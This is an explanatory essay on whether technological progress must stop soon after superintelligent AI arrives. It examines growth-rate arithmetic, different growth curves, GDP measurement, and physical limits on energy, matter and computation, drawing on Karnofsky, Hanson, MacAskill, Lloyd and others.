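# Whether technological progress must stop soon after superintelligent AI, and what limits to growth imply for the long run

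## The question and the quantities it concerns

Technological progress is growth in what people or machines can do with given resources: more light from a unit of energy, more grain from a field, a harder problem solved on the same computer. It differs from growth in the resources themselves, although the two have gone together for the past two centuries or so, in which the world economy has grown by a few percent a year. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research, could make both much faster. Writers on the long-run future often suppose that it would also bring technological progress to an early end, because a finite universe has only so much room for growth and such AI would use up the room quickly. The reasoning runs as follows:

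1. Growth at present rates cannot continue for long.
2. Superintelligent AI would speed growth up, so the limits would arrive early.
3. Technological progress ends when growth ends.
4. So technological progress stops soon after superintelligent AI arrives.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that present growth must be temporary, and his arithmetic supports premises 1 and 2. After about 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth, the economy would have to fit several present-day world economies into every atom of the galaxy. An economy that doubled every year would reach similar limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years.

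Premise 3 gets much less attention. Karnofsky expects people to run out of scientific insights, innovations and resources, but doesn't argue separately that the insights will run out when the resources do. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?*, disputes this step, arguing that discovery comes from accumulated thinking, most of which would happen after superintelligent AI arrives. The dispute also bears on whether people alive now have unusual influence over the future, since the philosopher William MacAskill regards the speed of present progress as the strongest argument that they do.

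Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe superintelligence more concretely, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. This is roughly equivalent to an entire research field working faster. They add that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

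Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization has attained nearly every capability that is physically possible and worth having. Technological progress can end before a civilization reaches this state, for example if a catastrophe destroys its laboratories or people lose interest in funding research. Growth can also continue after maturity, since a civilization could keep settling new star systems for a very long time using the same technology.

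### Five quantities that can grow

"Growth" in premises 1 and 3 can refer to at least five things:

- Physical resources: the matter and energy at a civilization's disposal.
- Computation: the number of elementary operations that its machines carry out.
- Technological capability: what it can do with a given amount of resources and computation.
- Real GDP: economic output adjusted for price changes.
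- Value: how good the resulting world is, in welfare or in whatever else is worth caring about.

Some common measures mix growth in resources with technological progress. Effective compute, for example, is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, the product of three factors. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, the computation that a dollar buys about 1.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Only the spending represents more resources going into computing. The other two factors are technological progress in hardware and software.

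Capability can grow a great deal while physical resources and computation stay constant. Suppose a laboratory buys no new chips and uses the same amount of electricity every year. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years it could do work on its old machines that would once have required 243 times as many.

Output can also grow without technological progress. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers robots that can produce everything, including more robots. If each robot can build *A* robots a year and the economy puts a share *s* of its output into new robots, the number of robots and total output both grow at the rate *sA*, even if nobody invents anything. With *A* equal to 1 and *s* equal to one fifth, output grows by 20 percent a year without new technology, for as long as the raw materials last.

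Real GDP is the most treacherous of the five, because it looks like a measure of size and is really an average of growth rates. Statisticians take the percentage growth of each good, weight it by the good's share of spending, and add up:

*g* = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + … + σₙ*g*ₙ

where *g*ᵢ is the growth rate of good *i* and σᵢ its share of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to the total. Trammell shows how far this can drift from welfare with an economy that at first produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and now they have music as well, so they are better off. But food becomes so plentiful that an extra helping is worth little, spending moves over to music,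 and growth in real GDP sinks from 5 percent towards 1 percent. The invention has raised value and lowered measured growth.

Such quantities already grow at very different rates in the American economy. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that in 2025 US spending on AI computation rose by 142 percent, the physical amount of computation by 214 percent, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000 percent, while GDP growth stayed moderate. The output estimate is the least certain because it relies on the falling price of a fixed level of performance on benchmark tests, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that nobody knows how closely benchmark performance follows economic value. Even a much smaller figure would leave a wide gap between these growth rates.

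### How a quantity can grow

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Polynomial growth follows a power of time, such as its cube. Linear growth is the simplest case, in which the quantity rises by the same amount in each interval. Logarithmic growth is slower still, and each gain of the same size takes several times as long as the one before. In saturating growth, the quantity levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

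Hyperbolic growth is a faster kind, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity rises. Mathematically, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Genewein and colleagues mention hyperbolic growth because AI that improves AI might produce it for a time, but they expect that in any finite system frictions would slow it long before that date, resulting in an S-curve.

The table shows five hypothetical quantities. Each starts at 1 and grows by about 2 percent in the first year; *t* is the number of years.

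| Type of growth | Formula | Year 100 | Year 1,000 | Year 10,000 | Growth rate in year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.02^*t* | 7.2 | 400 million | 10^86 | 2% |
| Polynomial (cubic) | (1 + 0.02*t*/3)^3 | 4.6 | 451 | 310,000 | 0.03% |
| Polynomial (linear) | 1 + 0.02*t* | 3 | 21 | 201 | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln(1 + 0.02*t*) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.002% |
| Saturating, with a ceiling of 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−*t*/45)) | 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

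In year 10,000 the linear quantity rises by 0.02, exactly as much as in year 1, and 99 percent of its total rise up to then has come after year 100. Its growth rate, however, has fallen to one hundredth of a percent, which most people would call stagnation. Even the logarithmic quantity never stops growing. It is still below 10 after ten thousand years, but after some 405,000 years it passes 10, the level at which the saturating quantity permanently levels off. The early years are a poor guide to these long-run differences, since in year 100 the saturating quantity is larger than all the others except the exponential one.

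Economists have a formula that covers most of this range. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, study quantities whose growth rate declines in proportion to the growth rate itself:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀(1 + αβ*t*)^(1/β)

Here *x*₀ is the starting value, α the initial growth rate and β a "damping coefficient". As β approaches zero, the path becomes exponential. A β of 1/3 gives the cubic row of the table, a β of 1 gives the linear row, and only an infinite β gives complete stagnation. For any positive, finite β, the growth rate falls towards zero but the quantity still grows without limit. Groth and colleagues object to treating all growth slower than exponential as stagnation. When they fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, β ranged from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. They do not claim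 that the formula describes the data better than a gradual approach to exponential growth would.

Something similar may have happened to productivity. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) examine total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It is the official statistic closest to a measure of technological capability. Setting the American level in 1947 at 1, they find that it has risen by about 0.025 a year ever since. That was a growth rate of 2.5 percent at the start, but only 1 percent sixty years later, when the level had reached 2.5. They also fitted a linear and an exponential model to the years up to 1983 and used both to predict the years from 1984 to 2019. The exponential model overshot, while the linear one came close. On this reading, productivity growth slowed in percentage terms because the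 yearly gain stayed the same while the level rose.

The finding is open to challenge. In *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online thread about an earlier version of the work, a commenter cites a critique concluding that exponential curves fit better over longer periods. Jones and colleagues themselves find that the yearly steps became much larger around 1930, and Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, places earlier jumps in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. Equal yearly steps may therefore describe growth within one era but not across several. Trammell's complaint also applies, because statisticians compute productivity from real GDP, and a wave of slow-growing new goods would depress both.

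*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) reports a similar split between publications, which have grown exponentially, and knowledge, which has grown linearly with bursts of faster growth around important developments. How to count knowledge is disputable, but the possibility of such a split is enough to separate premise 1 from premise 3. The arithmetic behind premise 1 rules out the top row of the table. It leaves open the cubic, linear and logarithmic rows, and in all of those progress continues without end. To conclude that technological progress stops, one needs a reason to think that capability follows the bottom row and some idea of where the ceiling is.

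### What "soon" can mean

The claim that technological progress must stop soon after superintelligent AI has at least three readings. Progress might stop within decades of superintelligence. It might stop within a small share of the future, which is a far weaker claim. If civilization lasts a billion years, progress could continue for a million years after superintelligence and still end in the first thousandth of that time. Or progress might continue indefinitely, but with most of it happening soon after superintelligence arrives. A civilization that made 99 percent of its advances in the ten years after superintelligence, and then spent a billion years on small refinements, would fit only the third reading.

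Whether most progress has already happened also depends on the scale used to measure it. On a linear scale, the cubic quantity in the table makes only 0.15 percent of its ten-thousand-year rise in the first thousand years. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, 48 percent of the progress happens in that first thousand years. Neither scale is wrong, and the choice depends on what one values. Someone who cares about the number of things a civilization can make may prefer the linear scale, while someone who thinks each tenfold improvement matters about as much as the last will prefer the logarithmic one. A claim that "the vast majority" of progress comes early or late means little unless it specifies the scale.

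### Which evidence bears on which premise

The arithmetic of compound growth and the physics of energy, heat and the speed of light bear on premise 1. Both directly limit physical resources and computation. How much they limit the other quantities depends on how closely those quantities are tied to matter and energy. Assessing capability therefore also requires results on how much improved algorithms can get from fixed hardware, and assessing value requires arguments about whether a fixed stock of matter can support ever more welfare.

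Premise 2 is a claim about speed, so the relevant evidence includes trends in computing, measurements of how much AI accelerates research, and estimates of how quickly machines could build more machines. This evidence cannot establish premise 3, that discovery ends when expansion does. The relevant evidence for premise 3 is the record of how much a given amount of thinking and experiment yields as the easy discoveries run out. If the yield falls slowly enough, a civilization with constant resources keeps inventing for as long as it keeps thinking. If it falls fast, or if there are only so many useful things to find, most of the inventing may be over within a few years of superintelligence.

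## Why two percent growth cannot last ten thousand years

A short calculation supports Premise 1, that growth at present rates cannot continue for long. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* every year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its original size after *T* years. At 2 percent a year, it doubles every 35 years and grows tenfold every 116 years, so after about 8,100 years it is 10^70 times as large. The galaxy contains no more than about 10^70 atoms, so from then on every atom would have to support more than today's entire world economy.

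### Three versions of the calculation

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in a 2009 blog post, *Limits To Growth*, and later versions build on it. He assumed that the world economy would keep doubling every 15 years, or growing about 4.7 percent a year. Ten thousand years contain 667 such doublings, which multiply the economy by about 10^200. Hanson assumed that this economy could use all the matter within a million light years. If today's economy supports ten billion people, the future one could support 10^210 people living as people do now, or 10^140 people for every atom. It could instead support fewer, richer people, such as one person per atom with a living standard 10^140 times today's.

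Much slower growth only postpones the problem. Hanson also considers an economy that doubles once a century, or about 0.7 percent growth a year, for a million years. It would grow by a factor of 10^3010, which works out to 10^2950 people per atom. He thinks it is physically impossible to create anything like that many worthwhile lives from one atom, and he doubts that living standards could rise far enough to make up the difference. He concludes that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations could feasibly grow. After that, a population that grew as fast as it could would get poorer.

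Karnofsky uses 2 percent, his estimate of growth in the richest economies. The world as a whole grows faster because poorer countries are catching up. He checked his estimate against American growth, which averaged 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2020 and about 2 percent over the last five of those years. The estimate still looks reasonable. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth in advanced economies of 2.1 percent for 2026 and 1.8 percent for 2027, according to Gulf News' *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (2026). The IMF forecast 3.1 and 3.4 percent for the whole world.

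After 8,200 years of 2 percent growth, the economy would be 3×10^70 times its present size. Karnofsky estimated the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing the highest estimate of its mass that he found, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so this method if anything gives too many atoms. It gives 5.4×10^69, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

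In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) assumes 2 percent growth continues for the full ten thousand years. The extra 1,800 years would multiply the economy by another 3×10^15, making it about 10^86 times its present size. He estimates that this would be 10^19 times present world output for every atom in the galaxy.

### How much the assumptions matter

Dividing 10^86 by 10^19 gives 10^67 atoms, a thousandth of the number Hanson used. The difference comes from the speed of light, which limits anything leaving Earth now to ten thousand light years in ten thousand years, while the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The figure of 10^67 fits the number of atoms within that distance, although MacAskill's paper refers to the whole galaxy. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, also gives 10^67 as the number of atoms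 within reach.

The disagreement shifts the date by only about 350 years, the time an economy growing at 2 percent takes to grow a thousandfold. The growth rate matters far more. Alexander notes that 3 percent growth for ten thousand years would multiply the economy by 10^128, instead of 10^86 at 2 percent. The table shows how many years the economy would take, at various growth rates, to reach one present-day world economy per atom.

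| Annual growth | Doubling time | Solar system (10^57 atoms) | Within 10,000 light years (10^67) | Whole galaxy (10^70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 100 years | 18,900 | 22,300 | 23,300 |
| 1% | 70 years | 13,200 | 15,500 | 16,200 |
| 2% | 35 years | 6,600 | 7,800 | 8,100 |
| 3% | 23 years | 4,400 | 5,200 | 5,500 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2,800 | 3,300 | 3,500 |

At 2 percent growth, a civilization confined to the solar system would reach this point only about 1,500 years before one that could use the whole galaxy.

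The weakest assumption is that one world economy per atom is close to the maximum. Nobody has derived that figure from physics, and it may be wrong by a very large factor. But even if every atom could support a trillion present-day world economies, 2 percent growth could continue for only another 1,400 years. For it to last a million years, the economy would have to become 10^8600 times as large as it is now. The calculation fails only if there is practically no limit to the value people can get from an atom. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested roughly this when he objected to Hanson that economics is about value, not matter.

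### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Something must therefore replace growth at today's rate, and Karnofsky looks for clues in the history of growth. On a logarithmic scale, a chart of the world economy since 1950 is nearly a straight line, which makes steady growth look normal. A chart that begins in 5000 BC shows thousands of years of very slow growth and then an almost vertical rise. Growth of a few percent a year began only a couple of hundred years ago, after a long period of acceleration.

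Karnofsky's data come from Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, in which David Roodman fitted a curve to this record. If extended, the curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes "infinite" growth to mean the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits, and he acknowledges debate over whether Roodman chose the right shape of curve.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made a well-known forecast of this kind. They fitted a line to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were joking about the date, which has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half. It had sped up for centuries, then slowed long before atoms ran short, and economic growth could do the same.

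Karnofsky describes three possible futures:

- **Stagnation.** Growth slows and eventually more or less stops, as the economy reaches its maximum size. Politics then turns on how to divide a fixed stock of wealth.
- **Explosion.** Growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, every week or even every hour, and then slows as it approaches the limits. Karnofsky thinks that a technology for copying human minds, or sufficiently advanced AI, could bring this about.
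- **Collapse.** A global catastrophe ends growth, and civilization never regains today's rate. Human extinction is the extreme case. Karnofsky considers asteroids and other natural disasters unlikely causes, and worries more about climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

The categories overlap, since an explosion that reaches the limits to growth ends in stagnation, though at a far higher level of wealth. "Stagnation" can also mean linear growth, in which people keep getting richer while the growth rate falls towards zero.

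Karnofsky doubts that gradual stagnation is the most likely of the three. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, a follow-up for sceptics, he says that he never meant the calculation as a mathematical proof, and asks why anyone would expect a trend of two centuries to last for another hundred centuries. He can imagine a civilization that gets enormously more value out of each atom. But he thinks it would need to understand what people value and how to arrange matter to provide it, and would then come close to the limits in a burst instead of improving by 2 percent a year for thousands of years.

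This is a guess about how discovery works, and it could easily be wrong. A burst of progress would be likely if the relevant principles were few and people found them all at about the same time. If people found them one at a time, each harder to find than the last, the same civilization might take a very long time to approach the same ceiling.

### Why the distant limit might matter now

Many readers of Karnofsky's argument asked why they should care about something thousands of years away. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that far more people will probably live over the next few billion years than over the next few generations. If everyone counts equally, their lives matter more in total than the near future does. He doubts that nobody alive today can affect all those people, because preventing a catastrophe that would end civilization would matter to every later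 generation. He says he would keep looking for such an example even if he knew of none.

Karnofsky also wants readers to notice how strange the present is. Cars, cranes and aeroplanes seem ordinary to people who grew up with them, but for almost all of the past nothing like them existed. Someone who had watched all of Earth's history would see two centuries of rapid growth as brief and unstable. He hopes this perspective makes people slower to dismiss odd predictions and better at spotting the ones that might come true.

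The point about future generations doesn't depend on the atom calculation and would hold even if growth could continue forever. The point about strangeness draws on the calculation only to a limited extent. A trend that must end at some time is a poor basis for confidence that the next century will resemble the last. But at 2 percent growth there is room for about 80 more centuries, and if the end were equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of its coming in this one would be little more than 1 percent. A case for a higher figure needs evidence about what could speed growth up or bring it down, which the atom calculation doesn't provide.

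### What the calculation establishes

If the economy can never exceed *N* times its present size, its average growth rate over *T* years cannot exceed *N*^(1/*T*) − 1. With *N* equal to 10^70, the maximum is about 1.6 percent a year over ten thousand years, 0.16 percent over a hundred thousand years and 0.016 percent over a million. The limit is mild over the next few millennia but becomes severe in the very long run. Slowing from 2 percent to 1.6 percent would keep the economy below one present-day world economy per atom for ten thousand years.

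MacAskill describes a larger change, the end of the present era, which he defines in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* as the time when growth falls below 1 percent a year. According to the table above, growth at exactly 1 percent could continue for about 16,000 years before the economy equaled one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

The ceiling applies to average growth, so fast growth could still return. A civilization that repeatedly collapsed and recovered could have any number of centuries of 2 percent growth, since each collapse would make room for the next recovery. Karnofsky allows for this when he calculates that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. More centuries could grow this fast only if the economy also shrank in many others.

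Eight thousand years is roughly the longest that steady 2 percent growth could last if one world economy per atom were the maximum, not a prediction of when it will end. Other limits may end it much sooner. Karnofsky cites a similar estimate for energy, in which consumption growing by 2.3 percent a year would exceed the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years. Growth could also slow as early as next year for ordinary reasons, such as falling birth rates.

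An economy run entirely by humans would face the same limit to growth, and AI could only bring that limit sooner.

Extending the argument from output to knowledge is harder to justify. Karnofsky thinks that science and technology have followed much the same path as the economy. In *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages deal with the years after 1500. He admits that such books may favour the recent past. Even if they don't, the page count is evidence that discovery sped up, not of how much remains to be found. So Karnofsky is adding an assumption when he says that technology presumably has limits too.

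Hanson makes the same assumption more openly. He argues that growth must slow because people will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and because the speed of light limits how quickly they can get more atoms. The second reason is physics, but the first is a claim about knowledge that could be false even if everything in the calculation is right.

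## Physical limits on energy, matter and computation

Hanson's physical reason for expecting growth to slow is the speed of light, which is the most distant of several limits on resources. An economy that used ever more energy would reach the other limits long before it ran out of reachable stars, starting with one on Earth.

### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases heat that would otherwise stay in the ground, and Earth can shed it only by radiating it into space. A planet radiates more only when it is warmer, so higher energy use raises the temperature even without greenhouse gas emissions. Balbi and Lingam (2025) calculate how far this warming could go in *Waste Heat and Habitability*.

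Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Spread over Earth's whole surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, very little beside the 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases that people have added. The warming Δ*T* in Balbi and Lingam's model is

Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1

where *T*₀ is the average temperature without waste heat (288 kelvin, or 15°C), *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, and *F* is the sunlight that the planet absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The power of one quarter appears because the heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero.

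Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Warming of about 6°C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide, according to earlier simulations, and warming of about 42°C could cause the planet to lose much of its liquid water. They find that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. For humans, that growth started around 1800, so more than 200 of those years have passed. Starting from today's energy use, their formula gives about 630 years of 1 percent growth before the lower threshold and 840 before the higher one. At 2 percent growth, both periods halve.

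The model is crude because it uses one average temperature for the whole planet and leaves out atmospheric changes that might add to the warming. But as in the atom calculation, such details shift the dates only modestly. Even if engineers cut the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth, they would gain just 230 more years at 1 percent growth.

Solar power adds relatively little heat for the energy it supplies, because most sunlight warms the planet anyway. The ground and clouds reflect about 30 percent of sunlight, and panels add heat only by absorbing light that would have been reflected. Perfect panels over the entire planet would supply about 8,400 times as much energy as people use today, but in Balbi and Lingam's model they would also warm the planet by about 27°C.

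This limits energy use on a planet where people want to live. But a civilization could move its power plants and factories into space, and machines might tolerate temperatures that would kill people.

### From sunlight to the reachable universe

The Sun emits about 3.8×10^26 watts, roughly two billion times what reaches Earth. A swarm of solar panels orbiting the Sun could in principle collect nearly all of it. The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from today's level to this limit and some others. The first two rows assume that the energy doesn't come from sunlight.

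| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 510 | 630 | 310 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42°C | 4,300 | 840 | 420 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,400 | 910 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2×10^13 | 3,070 | 1,540 |
| 10^21 stars as bright as the Sun | 2×10^34 | 7,930 | 3,990 |

The last row shows roughly how many stars a civilization leaving Earth now could ever reach. Energy use growing at 2 percent a year would require all of them within 4,000 years, but even light would take billions of years to reach most of them.

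In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe is reachable from Earth. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. It can eventually reach those that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can see matter out to 46.4 billion light years, so less than 5 percent of the galaxies in view, or about 20 billion, are within reach.

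About three more galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord (2020) points out in *The precipice* that this yearly loss is only about one part in five billion. That gives little reason to hurry, since a civilization that spent a million years preparing to leave would lose 0.02 percent of what it could have reached.

The amount of matter a civilization can reach depends much more on how fast it expands than on how early it starts. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light could reach 6×10^50 kilograms of matter, and one expanding at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 36 times as much. Only about 1 percent of this mass is in stars. Around 85 percent is dark matter, which might serve as fuel but probably couldn't be made into anything.

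The parts of a civilization this large could not all stay in contact. According to Ord, a traveller who goes more than half of the 16.5 billion light years can never return or send a message home. In about 150 billion years, the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it by gravity will lose contact with everything else. After that, the inhabitants of one group of galaxies could not use another group's resources or learn of its discoveries.

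### Growth at the speed of light

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give a formula for how fast a civilization could acquire resources along the way. After *t* years of expansion in every direction at the speed of light *c*, the civilization occupies a sphere of radius *ct*. If matter has an average density ρ, the mass inside is

*M*(*t*) = (4π/3)ρ*c*³*t*³

The mass therefore rises as the cube of time, and its growth rate is

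(d*M*/d*t*)/*M* = 3/*t*

The growth rate is 3/*t*, where *t* is the number of years since expansion began. This is 3 percent a year after a century, 2 percent after 150 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years and 0.0003 percent after a million. Each doubling of resources takes 26 percent of the time that has passed so far, so a civilization that had been expanding for a million years would need another 260,000 to double its resources again. A civilization that expands at a tenth of the speed of light has a thousandth of the matter it would have at light speed at any given date, but its growth rate is still 3/*t*.

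Matter is less evenly spread than the formula assumes. The nearest star after the Sun is four light years away, so for the first few years there is almost nothing to acquire. The Milky Way is a disc, and once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the territory reached grows roughly with the square of time, which lowers the growth rate to 2/*t*. A gap of about a million light years separates the Milky Way and its small satellite galaxies from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Over billions of years, the expansion of space slows the gains further, until no more matter is within reach.

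These limits don't prevent very fast growth within the solar system. Light crosses it in hours, so an economy there could grow exponentially until it had used up the Sun's output and the planets. Its resources would then grow polynomially for billions of years before leveling off. It would acquire nearly all its matter in the polynomial phase, when its growth rate was close to zero.

### Energy, speed and memory in a computer

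Computers face limits of their own. The best known is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

*E* ≥ *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 3×10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3×10^20 erasures.

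Lloyd explains the origin of the limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Erasing a bit leaves a memory cell at 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Under the laws of physics, two different states never become the same state, so the erased information must move elsewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, which is the amount of information needed to fully describe their microscopic state, and an increase in entropy at temperature *T* means that heat is released.

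A computer that erases no information avoids the energy loss that erasure causes. Some logical operations are reversible: if the output of NOT is 1, the input must have been 0. Others, such as AND, lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. An ideal machine recovers the energy that drives each step.

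A real computer cannot run without using energy, because it has to correct errors and repeatedly erase the record of them. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that if each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, correction adds about ε log(1/ε) of entropy per step. The energy required therefore grows with the length of the calculation, however reliable the machine, but it can still be tiny. With one error in a trillion steps, a computer could take about 25 billion steps using only the energy needed to erase a single bit.

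Energy also limits speed. According to a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a physical system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least a time of πħ/2*E* to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10^−34 joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the number of operations per second cannot exceed

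2*E*/πħ

Lloyd applies this to one kilogram of matter. Its total energy, by *E* = *mc*², is 9×10^16 joules, which allows 5.4×10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each processor then runs more slowly. The computer need not use up the energy, because the theorem concerns how much energy a machine contains. Landauer's limit concerns how much it turns into heat.

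Memory has a ceiling as well. A system can store no more bits than it takes to tell its possible states apart, and Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter and radiation in a volume of one litre could hold about 2×10^31. A more general limit, the Bekenstein bound, applies to anything of energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*:

*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

This gives 1.6×10^42 bits for the same kilogram in the same litre. Nobody knows how to get near that figure, but the bound shows that the memory is finite.

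In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extends the calculation to all the matter that could have influenced us since the Big Bang. That matter could have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. By a generous estimate, all the computers built by 2001 had performed fewer than 10^32 operations.

### How much of this engineers could reach

Lloyd's kilogram computer is a thought experiment about physical limits, and nobody could build it as described. The machine would have to turn its matter into radiation at several hundred million degrees to use all its energy for computing, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors fast enough would require a power flow of 4×10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

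He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes through the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, less than a ten-billionth of the ultimate limit. This machine is far more realistic, since small quantum computers already store bits on single atoms, but it would still have practical problems. Reading 10^23 bits one at a time, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

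The gap is even wider for large-scale memory. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Bekenstein bound would allow the Milky Way to hold about 10^106 bits. If engineers turned all its ordinary matter into carbon and stored one bit per atom, it would hold about 10^67 bits.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from present technology and estimate by how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) chip efficiency and the energy available to run chips could increase. They estimate the room for better software separately. They call the paper a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

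| Source of growth | How they arrive at it | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips of the present kind | Room for a 200-fold improvement | 2 |
| Chips close to the Landauer limit | From 10^13 to 3×10^19 arithmetic operations per joule | 6 in all |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and energy capture 3,000-fold | 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | A billion times more energy than on Earth | 9 more |

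Together, the last three rows allow AI to use 10^20 times as much computation as it does now, or about 66 doublings.

The chip estimate assumes that an arithmetic operation needs to erase only about ten bits. It fits well with a separate figure from Reilly and Lloyd, who estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^−16 joules per operation, roughly 30,000 times the Landauer limit. At 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, each one uses as much energy as a thousand such transistor operations. About four and a half orders of magnitude of improvement would therefore have to come from using less energy per erasure, and two from erasing fewer bits per arithmetic operation. Reversible computers could go beyond the Landauer limit, but Davidson and colleagues don't try to estimate how far.

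Producing the amount of energy estimated for Earth would conflict with keeping the planet habitable. Producing 3,000 times as much energy as today with perfect solar panels would mean covering more than a third of Earth's surface. In Balbi and Lingam's model, that would warm the planet by about 10°C, well past their lower threshold. To preserve the biosphere, people would have to stop earlier or collect the energy in space.

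Even the full 20 orders of magnitude fall far short of what physics allows. Room-temperature computers running at the Landauer limit on the Sun's entire output could erase about 10^47 bits per second. Lloyd's single kilogram of exploding plasma would perform several thousand times as many operations per second. So a civilization could exhaust every kind of improvement that anyone can now describe in engineering terms and still be far from the ultimate limits. No one knows whether it could ever reach them.

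### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder place. A refrigerator doesn't help, because running it takes at least as much energy as it saves. But the universe is cooling. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills all of space, has a temperature of about 3 kelvin today and gets colder as space expands.

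Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization wanting to compute as much as possible should therefore store its energy and wait. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of space will level off at around 3×10^−30 kelvin, and a joule will then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as it is now. By this estimate, the mass of Earth alone could eventually power more computation than the observable universe could if all of it were used as fuel today. They suggest that we might see no alien civilizations because they are dormant until the universe cools, and call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

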